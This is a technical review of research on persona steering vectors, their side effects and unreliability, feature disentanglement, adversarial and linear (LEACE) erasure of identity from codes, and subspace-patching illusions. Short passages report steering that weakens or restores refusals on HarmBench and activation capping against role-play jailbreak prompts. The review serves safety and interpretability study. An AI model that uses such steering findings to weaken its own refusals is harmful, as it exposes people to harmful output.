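Tests of general ability can miss important side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examines a technique in which developers add a persona vector for a trait while training a model on data that would teach it that trait, then remove the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the model's weights to encode it.

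They trained three models on data that encourage hallucination and raised the vector's strength from 0 to 3. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points in any series, and hallucination scores stayed at 70% or higher. But the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test, fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5 7B. The vector affected refusals far more than hallucination, the trait it was made for.

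This side effect was welcome, but others may not be. With the sycophancy vector, Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its results on a different safety test improved slightly. Each result comes from a single run. The hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage.

Subtracting a persona vector during generation brought every trait below 6%, but subtracting the hallucination vector at full strength also cut the coherence of Llama's answers to 40%.

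Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger losses of ability in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. Instead of adding one vector, they changed the activity of selected neurons to produce high or low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings improved instruction-following, by 11 to 15 points on average, but harmed multi-step reasoning, by as much as 39.5 points for low extraversion. Because high and low levels of every trait changed each of these abilities in the same direction, much of the effect probably comes from disturbing the neurons rather than from the personality trait.

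Steering one trait also moves others. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) made vectors for the Big Five and then adjusted them to be exactly perpendicular. A language model rated the steered answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table shows the difference in ratings between steering a trait up and steering it down in Llama 3 8B.

| Steered trait | Change, original vectors | Largest other change | Change, perpendicular vectors | Largest other change |
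|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism, −3.5 | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −2.9 | 2.9 | Agreeableness, 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −3.1 | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness, 2.8 | 3.7 | Neuroticism, −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 | 3.2 | Agreeableness, −3.1 |

Making the vectors perpendicular barely reduced the largest unwanted change, which averaged 3.1 points before the adjustment and 2.9 after it, about as much as the intended change. The answers also seemed to become less fluent, judging by comparison with the scores in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), which used the unadjusted vectors.

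Perpendicular steering vectors can have overlapping effects because the model may compute a trait along a different direction from the one the researcher adds to steer it. Suppose the vector for openness is (1, 0) and the vector for agreeableness is (0, 1), but later layers calculate agreeableness as half the first coordinate plus the second. Adding the openness vector then raises agreeableness by 0.5.

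Some of the overlap may come from the traits themselves or from the judge. An answer that is warmer and more curious also sounds less anxious, so a judge could reasonably give it a lower neuroticism score even if the model had a fully separate direction for each trait.

Steering vectors can also fail when combined. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that simple methods fail to control several traits at once because the vectors interfere. Zeng and colleagues steered all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3 8B, with both vectors at full strength. The model expressed both traits in 64 pairs, one trait suppressed the other in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points in 40. Some of these failures would occur regardless of the vectors' geometry, since an answer can hardly be both impolite and agreeable.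 Two full-strength vectors also usually push the model further from its normal activity than one does.

### When steering backfires

All these results are averages, and the effect on a single prompt can be quite different. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), by Tan, Chanin and colleagues, was the first paper to measure how a vector's effect varies across examples. Some concepts could not be steered, and some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. Vectors also tended to generalise less well to behaviour that the model doesn't normally show, which is often what people want steering for.

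*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a workshop paper that preceded Braun's thesis, reports that 29% to 43% of test examples moved in the wrong direction, depending on how the researchers prompted for training examples, even though the average moved in the right one. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, around half of the examples reversed. The average effect can easily be positive despite such reversals. For example, effects of 3, 3, 2, −1 and −1 have an average of 1.2, though two of the five are negative.

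The simplest linear account does not easily explain reversals. If the model always computed the strength of a behaviour as $w \cdot h$, for some fixed vector $w$, then adding $v$ to $h$ would change that strength by the same amount, $w \cdot v$, for every input, even if that amount were too small or had the wrong sign.

One possible explanation is that the measurement changes from example to example. Many of these tests are multiple-choice questions. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 1 but also raises those of option A by 2. The total effect is 3 when the sycophantic answer is option A and −1 when it is option B. If each arrangement is equally common, the vector makes the sycophantic answer less likely in half of the examples, even though every effect is linear. Tan and colleagues found that biases like this, tied to an answer's token or position, often caused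 the unreliability. Simple changes to the training data didn't remove them.

Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions to look for signs in the training data that steering would fail. One good predictor was how closely the differences between matched examples agreed in direction. In the earlier example, (2, 1) and (2, −1) point in nearly the same direction as their average, while (1, 3) and (1, −3) point well away from theirs. Another good predictor was how far apart examples with and without the behaviour were along the vector's direction, relative to the spread within each group. Both results fit Braun's suspicion that a single direction is sometimes a poor match for the feature.

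Researchers can calculate both measures before steering and use them to rule out unpromising vectors. The measures predict which behaviours are hard to steer, but not which prompts will backfire. Gao and colleagues also cite later work in which such estimates didn't consistently match steering results.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao and colleagues blame the variation between prompts on overlap between the directions of different concepts. Let $r$ represent the model's original output for some prompt, and let $r_c$ represent a fluent output that also expresses the target concept. The ideal steering vector for that prompt is $d = r_c - r$. Expressing the concept fluently may require several changes at once, so $d$ is a sum of contributions from many concepts:

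$$d = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how much it changes. Each contribution has a part along $d$ and a part at right angles to it. The sideways parts must cancel, because their sum would otherwise point away from $d$.

A real steering vector is computed from many other texts, so it usually won't point exactly along this prompt's $d$. Nothing cancels its component perpendicular to $d$. If that component favours the target concept, the concept appears at a lower steering strength. If it favours competing concepts, the target appears only at a higher strength or never.

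The name comes from picturing $d$ as the axis of a cylinder and the sideways part as a clock hand on the end face. Some positions of the hand help steering and others hinder it, and which ones do so varies from prompt to prompt.

Someone who knows $d$ can calculate the length of the hand. But $d$ doesn't determine which positions help, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector. In the superposition example, the triangle's three directions satisfy $v_1 = -v_2 - v_3$, so the same difference could mean adding the first concept or removing the other two. Gao and colleagues conclude that overall trends are predictable but the result for an individual prompt isn't.

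They tested the idea on 100 concepts from ordinary text, code and mathematics, using Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. For each test prompt, they estimated $d$ and gradually shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to it. When more of the perpendicular part remained, the target concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also became incoherent at lower strengths. This is what the hypothesis predicts. However, keeping more of the perpendicular part also makes the whole vector longer, and a stronger push in almost any direction might make the text incoherent in a similar way.

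The hypothesis also predicts how the effect's strength depends on the angle between the steering vector and $d$. The results matched a formula of the predicted form, though Gao and colleagues chose its exponents to fit the data.

The test of unpredictability compared pairs of prompts. If $d$ determined which sideways directions help, prompts with similar values of $d$ should respond to a steering vector at similar strengths. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. This result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits several other explanations. For instance, two prompts can need a similar change while starting from very different points, and the later layers may respond differently to each.

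Maps of individual prompts give more direct evidence. Gao and colleagues optimised vectors to produce a chosen output, used them to define an axis and a plane, and measured how well steering worked at points around the axis. The helpful and unhelpful sectors stayed in nearly the same places as the steering strength changed. This shows that the direction of a vector's sideways part matters for a given prompt, but not that overlapping linear concepts are the reason. The axis itself is less informative because every search began from a multiple of $d$.

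### Features that look separate but steer together

Separation is easier to judge when every concept in the text is known. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, therefore generated sentences from a grammar that set each one's voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment and subject area. They could make these concepts as correlated as they liked by controlling, for example, how often positive sentiment occurred with science. They ran over 380,000 sentences through two small models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations without using the labels.

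The features in the autoencoders' dictionaries looked well separated on correlational measures. Most predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover all four concepts almost perfectly. The main weakness was that each concept was spread over several features, and a probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving. These results suggested that steering with a feature might not change its concept much but would not affect the others.

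Steering, however, strengthened many other concepts along with the target. Mueller and colleagues took the feature most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. They calculated selectivity by dividing the change in the target by the total change in the values of all the other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the correlation in the training data.

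A score of 0.25 means that the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one, but they are spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so each moved by roughly half as much as the target. That is still a lot for features that had seemed to represent one concept each, though some features were much more selective.

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once and found that their effects added up. The sum of the two separate effects explained 98% to 100% of the variation in the joint effect. So the features didn't interfere with each other, but each still affected several concepts. For example, if one feature raises the log-odds of past tense by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 2, using both raises them by 2.5 and 3.

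This additivity may make the problem partly fixable. If effects also scale with strength, adding the first feature in full and subtracting half of the second changes the log-odds of past tense by 1.75 and leaves sentiment unchanged. The correction works only for side effects that someone has measured, and only if the effects are similar for every input, which the reversals show isn't always true.

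The experiment sets a feature to five times its normal maximum, which takes the model well outside its usual activity, and smaller changes might give cleaner results. The feature that best detects a concept in the input may also be the wrong one for controlling it in the output, since earlier work that Mueller and colleagues cite found that these two groups of features hardly overlap. Even so, the experiment shows that features can pass standard tests of disentanglement and still fail when used to change one concept at a time.

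### Uses that need only partial separation

A steering vector can be useful if it reliably changes the target trait and its side effects are tolerable, so someone who wants a friendlier chatbot may not care whether friendliness has its own direction. Similarly, a face swap can be convincing even though the jawline partly follows the old face.

The best evidence for this view comes from Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They used differences between mean activations to steer Big Five traits in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Unlike many earlier researchers, they kept increasing the steering strength until the text stopped being fluent. Steering beat a well-established personality prompt in 11 of the 14 models, and combining the two beat either alone in 13. The target trait usually changed almost linearly with steering strength,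 with a straight line explaining at least 85% of the variation in 89% of cases, and the text generally remained fluent.

Steering one trait also moved others. Blas and colleagues' leakage score, where 0 means no relation to the steered trait, was 0.4 for Qwen3 8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The score averages correlations, so it measures how consistently the other traits moved with the steered one, not how far they moved. The straight lines also need some caution, because the classifiers that scored the traits were trained on the same statements used to make the steering vectors.

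Instructions in a prompt can override a steering vector. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found directions for the Big Five personality traits that were nearly perpendicular to one another and worked well as probes, but their effect as steering vectors depended strongly on context. Explicit descriptions of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode the vectors. This result is compatible with Blas and colleagues' success in combining prompts with vectors, since theirs pushed the model the same way.

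Another approach is to steer only when necessary. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a system that sets the strength of each trait vector to suit the situation. MMLU scores stayed the same or improved slightly, but the system set the strengths close to zero on those questions. The result shows that the system avoids unnecessary steering, but it provides little evidence about whether personality and knowledge are separate inside the model.

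Lu and colleagues' *activation capping* also depends on the input. They set a minimum value $\tau$ for the model's position along the Assistant Axis and change a vector only if it falls below that value:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0),$$

where $v$ has length 1. If $\tau$ is 5, a vector at position 2 moves up by 3, while one at position 7 stays where it is. Ordinary steering would have moved both by the same amount. An answer in the model's normal character therefore passes through largely unchanged, so it matters less if the axis also carries some content.

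Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model a harmful character to play. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the minimum value using these same tests, so the trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving capabilities may be less favourable on new ones.

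## Testing whether identity information is gone

Steering can show that a direction changes the output. It's harder to show that a code contains no identity information, because the claim covers every possible way of reading the code.

Sometimes we can prove that identity information is gone. In the two-speaker examples, we know every code and how often it occurs, so we can calculate the mutual information between code and speaker directly. A code's size also limits how much information it can carry. For example, a code with only four possible values can't carry more than two bits. Neither approach helps much with a trained network whose codes are hundreds of continuous numbers and whose inputs are real photographs, so researchers instead try to predict identity from the code and measure how accurate the predictions are.

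### What a probe can show

A failed probe shows only that this probe, trained on these data, found no identity information. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, mention the extreme case of a code that carries the information in encrypted form, which no feasible classifier could read. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce encryption, but a probe can also fail because it has too few examples or its decision boundary has the wrong shape. The test can also be too hard, as when a classifier could rarely name the speaker from Kanade's content tokens.

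A successful probe may find information that the network doesn't use, as with the duplicated speaker coordinate. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (such as noun or verb) from one layer at a time of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. This hurt BERT's performance most at layer 11, although linear probes identified parts of speech best at earlier layers.

Almost any deletion harms a network a little. An older method had to remove 360 dimensions from BERT and did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE removed 17. Belrose and colleagues therefore also deleted random subspaces of the same size for comparison. In LLaMA 7B, random deletion at every layer left the prediction loss at 0.69 bits per byte, while erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised it to 1.73, so LLaMA seems to rely on this information. A cruder erasure method raised the loss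 to 3.24 and would have exaggerated this reliance.

### Adversaries that lose too easily

Several of the systems described earlier use an adversary to remove identity during training. In the usual form, the adversary $a$ predicts identity $z$ from the code $h(x)$, while the encoder $h$ and a classifier $c$ for the main task $y$ learn to do the task and make the adversary fail:

$$\min_{h,\,c}\; L\big(c(h(x)), y\big) - L\big(a(h(x)), z\big), \qquad \min_a\; L\big(a(h(x)), z\big).$$

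Identity information can remain in the codes even after the adversary's accuracy falls to chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked for this by training a new classifier on the finished codes. In one experiment, the network predicted the sentiment of tweets while the adversary tried to tell African-American from Standard American English, a proxy for the author's race. The two dialects were equally common, so chance was 50%. The adversary ended at 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%.

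Without an adversary, classifier accuracy was 64.5%, so the adversarial training had removed a good part of the information but not all of it. Across four combinations of task and attribute, newly trained classifiers were 56.0% to 63.1% accurate. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy for race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

One possible reason a fresh classifier beats an identical adversary that trained alongside the encoder is that the encoder keeps changing the code while the adversary trains. Suppose the code is +1 for person A and −1 for person B. Once the adversary learns this, the encoder can switch the signs, and the adversary is wrong until it relearns them. Averaged over training, the adversary might be right half the time, even though the code always identifies the person perfectly. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets their fresh classifiers consistently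 got right contained rarer words, which may have had too few training updates for the encoder to learn to disguise them.

Stronger adversaries didn't reliably fix the problem. Using five adversaries at once lowered the figure for race to 54.8%, but none of the larger adversaries tested improved on the original. With ten adversaries, or one weighted too heavily, the network stopped learning its main task.

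In *Multiple-Attribute Text Rewriting*, Lample, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) found the same thing when changing attributes such as the sentiment of a review. As they increased the adversarial penalty, the adversary got worse at recognising sentiment, but a classifier trained afterwards still recovered it easily. They then dropped the adversary and trained the system partly by having it rewrite a sentence and then restore the original. The system rewrote sentences well, so it could change an attribute without removing information about it from the latent representation.

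### Details hidden in a map

Information can also survive unnoticed in the output itself. CycleGAN is a pair of networks that translate between two unpaired collections of images and, like UNIT, learn partly from a round-trip loss. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) examined a version trained on aerial photographs and maps. Turning a photograph into a map should lose most of the detail, yet the network that turned maps back into photographs restored features of the original that weren't visible in the map.

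The first network had stored the details needed for the reconstruction as a faint, fine-grained pattern in the map. If each pixel has 256 levels of brightness, choosing between an even and an odd level stores one bit per pixel without a visible change. Adding a little noise to the map spoiled the reconstruction, as expected if the details were in a faint signal.

The same could happen in any swapping system trained with a round-trip loss. A face swap that looks entirely like person A could still contain faint traces of person B, because the loss rewards the network for keeping information that helps it reconstruct B. Human raters would probably miss these traces, and a recognition network trained only on ordinary photographs might too.

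### Weak and strong penalties

Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026) show in *TraceDiffusion* how hard it still is to choose the strength of a penalty. They wanted to generate faces that keep 40 of a photographed person's attributes, such as hair colour and smiling, without looking like that person. Their system uses separate codes for identity and attributes, and each should hide the information held in the other.

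For the identity code, they compared an adversary with CLUB, which estimates an upper bound on the mutual information between two variables and penalises it. They scored attribute leakage with AUROC, the probability that a linear probe ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The last column shows how often the nearest code belonged to the same person. None of the people in these tests appeared in the encoder's training data.

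| Length of identity code | Penalty | Attribute leakage | Right person nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | None | 0.890 | 80.8% |
| 512 | Adversary | 0.640 | 1.7% |
| 512 | CLUB | 0.840 | 78.4% |
| 64 | CLUB | 0.678 | 75.5% |
| 64 | CLUB, stronger | 0.637 | 8.9% |
| 32 | None | 0.815 | 73.9% |
| 32 | CLUB | 0.640 | 71.8% |

The adversary nearly destroyed the identity code without clearing it of attributes. The best compromise was a short code with a moderate penalty, but it still leaked attribute information: a linear probe scored 0.640. In another comparison, Dombrowski and colleagues count any score above 0.55 as a failure. Linear probes may also miss information that a nonlinear probe would find.

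Removing identity from the attribute code looked easier. The strongest penalty lowered the rate of finding the right person from 7.6% to 4.1%, while the average score for reading attributes fell from 0.894 to 0.865. But a baseline search using only the attributes finds the right person 20.5% of the time. A code that preserves the attributes well should allow a similar rate, so the 4.1% probably understates how often a better search could find the right person from the code.

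The generated pictures revealed a further route for identity. One can run a diffusion model backwards to find the starting noise that corresponds to a given photograph. When a model that received only the attribute code started from such noise, an independent recognition network matched 40.3% of its pictures to the original person. From random noise the figure was 0.7%. The code was the same in both cases, so most of the identity seems to have travelled in the starting noise, much as the target's face travels through skip connections in a face swapper. (Steering the model away from the person's identity code brought the 40.3% down to 1.3%.)

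### What linear erasure guarantees

*Concept erasure* changes a finished code so that a stated class of methods can no longer read some feature from it. LEACE does this for linear predictors, meaning those that compute $Wx + b$ from a code $x$. Belrose and colleagues prove that no such predictor can beat the best constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every identity has the same mean code:

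$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{identity} = i] = \mathbb{E}[x] \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A linear predictor's average output for one person depends only on that person's mean code. With a convex loss, replacing each output with the average output for that person never increases the average loss. If all the mean codes are equal, that average is the same for everyone, so a single constant does at least as well as the predictor.

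LEACE makes the means equal while changing the codes as little as possible on average. It rescales the space so that the codes vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with identity, and undoes the rescaling.

For example, suppose content $c$ and identity $s$ are independent, each is −1 or 1, and the code is $(c, c + s)$. Setting the second coordinate to zero removes identity but changes the code by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with $c$, its best estimate from the first coordinate, which also removes identity but reduces that distance to 1.

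LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one can still identify the person. For example, suppose the code is a single number, which is −1 or 1 for pictures of person A and −3 or 3 for pictures of person B, with all four values equally common. Both people's codes average 0, so LEACE removes nothing. But squaring the code gives 1 for A and 9 for B, which identifies the person every time.

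A linear rule that guesses "B" whenever the number exceeds 2 is right in three of the four cases (75%). This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. A probe trained with the usual logistic loss would predict a 50% probability of "B" in every case, so it would not find this rule.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what linear probes and small neural networks could recover from celebrity photographs after erasure. The study used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling, rather than identity, from the codes of four image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure, but the LEACE theorem guarantees that score, so it isn't evidence that the information is gone. On new people, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and small neural networks scored between 0.863 and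 0.903.

### Erasing identity can reveal it

He and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to erasing identity from a whole collection. Take the earlier example in which 80% of A's pictures and 20% of B's show a smile, and let the code be 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise. The means are 0.8 and 0.2. If the erasure makes them equal by subtracting 0.6 from A's codes, they become:

| | Smiling | Not smiling | Mean |
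|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Before the change, a smiling picture of either person had the same code. Now anyone who knows the picture shows a smile can tell from its code who is in it.

He and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable when content and identity each have only two possible values, as here. If the two are associated, a code that is independent of identity but carries some information about content must reveal something about identity to anyone who knows the content. With richer content, such as the words of a sentence, a code can sometimes avoid the conflict by keeping only an aspect of the content that is unrelated to identity, but it then loses the rest.

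Even when content and identity are independent, a code can pass a test that looks for identity in the code alone and fail one that also uses the content. For example, if content and identity are independent fair coin flips and the code records only whether they match, the code alone gives no information about identity, but the code and content together determine it exactly.

In a medical example, the content was a collapsed lung and the feature to hide was a chest tube, which often accompanies the treatment. After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube from the chest X-ray codes, scoring 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, where chance is 0.5. The overall score did not reveal this. The best attack scored 0.804, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone, so the codes seemed to add nothing.

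### Removing identity from CLIP, DINO and SSCD

In April 2026, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, tried to remove personal identity from four encoders that weren't trained to recognise people: CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD, which detects copied images. They averaged the codes of 20 pictures for each of 320 people and subtracted the overall average. The strongest $r$ directions among these 320 vectors form the columns of a matrix $U_r$, and the cleaned code is

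$$\tilde z = \frac{Pz}{\lVert Pz \rVert}, \qquad P = I - U_r U_r^\top.$$

This is the same kind of projection used to remove speaker directions from speech codes. The value of $r$ was 256 for DINOv2 and 192 for the other models.

A probe classified pairs of pictures as showing the same person or different people, using a threshold meant to accept only one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. The test used 80 people who were in neither the training data nor the data used to set the threshold. The table shows the percentage of true matches the probe accepted on celebrity photographs, with 16 pictures per person available for training.

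| Encoder | Linear, before | Linear, after | Non-linear, before | Non-linear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8% | 13.0% | 26.9% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| ArcFace | 94.0% | – | 92.8% | – |

After the projection, a linear probe on CLIP still accepted 13.0% of true matches, compared with 0.01% expected by chance at this threshold. George and colleagues' description of linear access as near chance therefore doesn't fit CLIP. The results were better on a second collection, where the probe accepted 2.3% of true matches for CLIP and at most 1.5% for the rest.

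The CLIP row also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that identity information is gone. Someone who had run only the non-linear probe would have seen 0.5% and concluded that the identity was gone, but a simpler probe could still find a lot of it. The non-linear probe may have overfitted to the people in the training set.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. The celebrity test had only about 6,400 pairs of strangers, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000. The paper also gives two different figures after the projection, 13.0% in one place and 3.5% in another, for what seems to be the same CLIP test.

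George and colleagues also tried to reconstruct faces from the codes with four methods, and used recognition networks to check whether the results matched the real person. This worked for 67% to 100% of ArcFace's codes, depending on the method. For the other encoders it worked less than 10% of the time, both before and after the projection. These results suggest that the other encoders' codes held little usable identity to begin with, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the projection removed it.

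They conclude that identity lies in a compact subspace that transfers between collections. A projection fitted on one collection usually worked on the other, which gives some support to the claim of transfer. The claim that the subspace is compact is more doubtful, because the projection removes between a third and a half of the dimensions for the encoder sizes they list. They report a cosine above 0.99 between the best-aligned directions of the two collections' subspaces, but two random subspaces of that size would reach about 0.94 or more.

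The deletion did little harm to other uses. CLIP and the DINO encoders kept at least 93% of their accuracy at classifying ordinary objects, depending on the test, while SSCD kept about 85%. This suggests that much of the information that identifies people isn't needed to recognise objects, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of information are separate.

### Patching a direction that the network doesn't use

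*Subspace patching* is activation patching restricted to a chosen direction or subspace. With a single direction, the researcher replaces only the part of B's code along that direction with the matching part of A's code. If the output changes from B's to A's, a natural conclusion is that the network stores the difference along that direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can go wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Let $x$ be 1 for person A and −1 for person B, and suppose a network computes

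$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Only the third coordinate both records identity and affects the output. The first also records identity, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it never changes.

A's code is $(1, 0, 1)$ and B's is $(-1, 0, -1)$. Patching B with A's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ adds $(1, 1, 0)$ to B's code. The result is $(0, 1, -1)$, and the output is $2 - 1 = 1$, exactly A's output. The patch succeeds even though the direction leaves out the third coordinate, the only one the network normally uses. It uses the difference between A and B in the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which is normally zero.

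Patching the coordinates one at a time reveals the problem. Exchanging the first doesn't change the output, and neither does exchanging the second, because it is 0 for both people. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 on two tasks, choosing the right name to end a sentence and recalling facts. A search that optimises a direction for its effect on the output can easily find them, because its objective doesn't favour the route that the network normally uses.

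In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the word "illusion". They argue that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet the definition of an illusion, so the proposed check can reject good explanations. They also argue that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

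This is partly a disagreement about the purpose of an explanation. The patched direction in the example works as well as any other for controlling the output, but it's misleading about where the network stores identity, and we can't tell that from the patch's success.

### Matching the test to the claim

Separation in output is the easiest to test, as long as the test measures identity and content in the output without relying on the system's own codes. To test separation in information, researchers need to try to recover identity from the content code, using either several kinds of newly trained probes or a decoder that receives only that code. To test separation in geometry, they need evidence about both identity and content, inside and outside the proposed subspace.

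| Test | Sense it bears on | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps scored by independent measures | Output | Correct swaps for the kinds of input and starting noise tested |
| Adversary at chance during training | Information | Very little until a fresh classifier also fails |
| Fresh probes and content-only decoders fail on new people | Information | These readers find little identity; others may find more |
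| Equal mean codes, as after LEACE | Information, for linear predictors only | No linear gain under a convex loss on the data used for fitting |
| Probes that know the content fail | Information beyond the content | The code adds little that these probes can use |
| Deleting a subspace removes identity and spares content, for new people | Geometry | Much of the readable identity lies in that subspace and content doesn't depend on it |
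| Adding or patching a direction changes identity alone | Output, for that edit | The direction can control identity, whether or not the network normally uses it |
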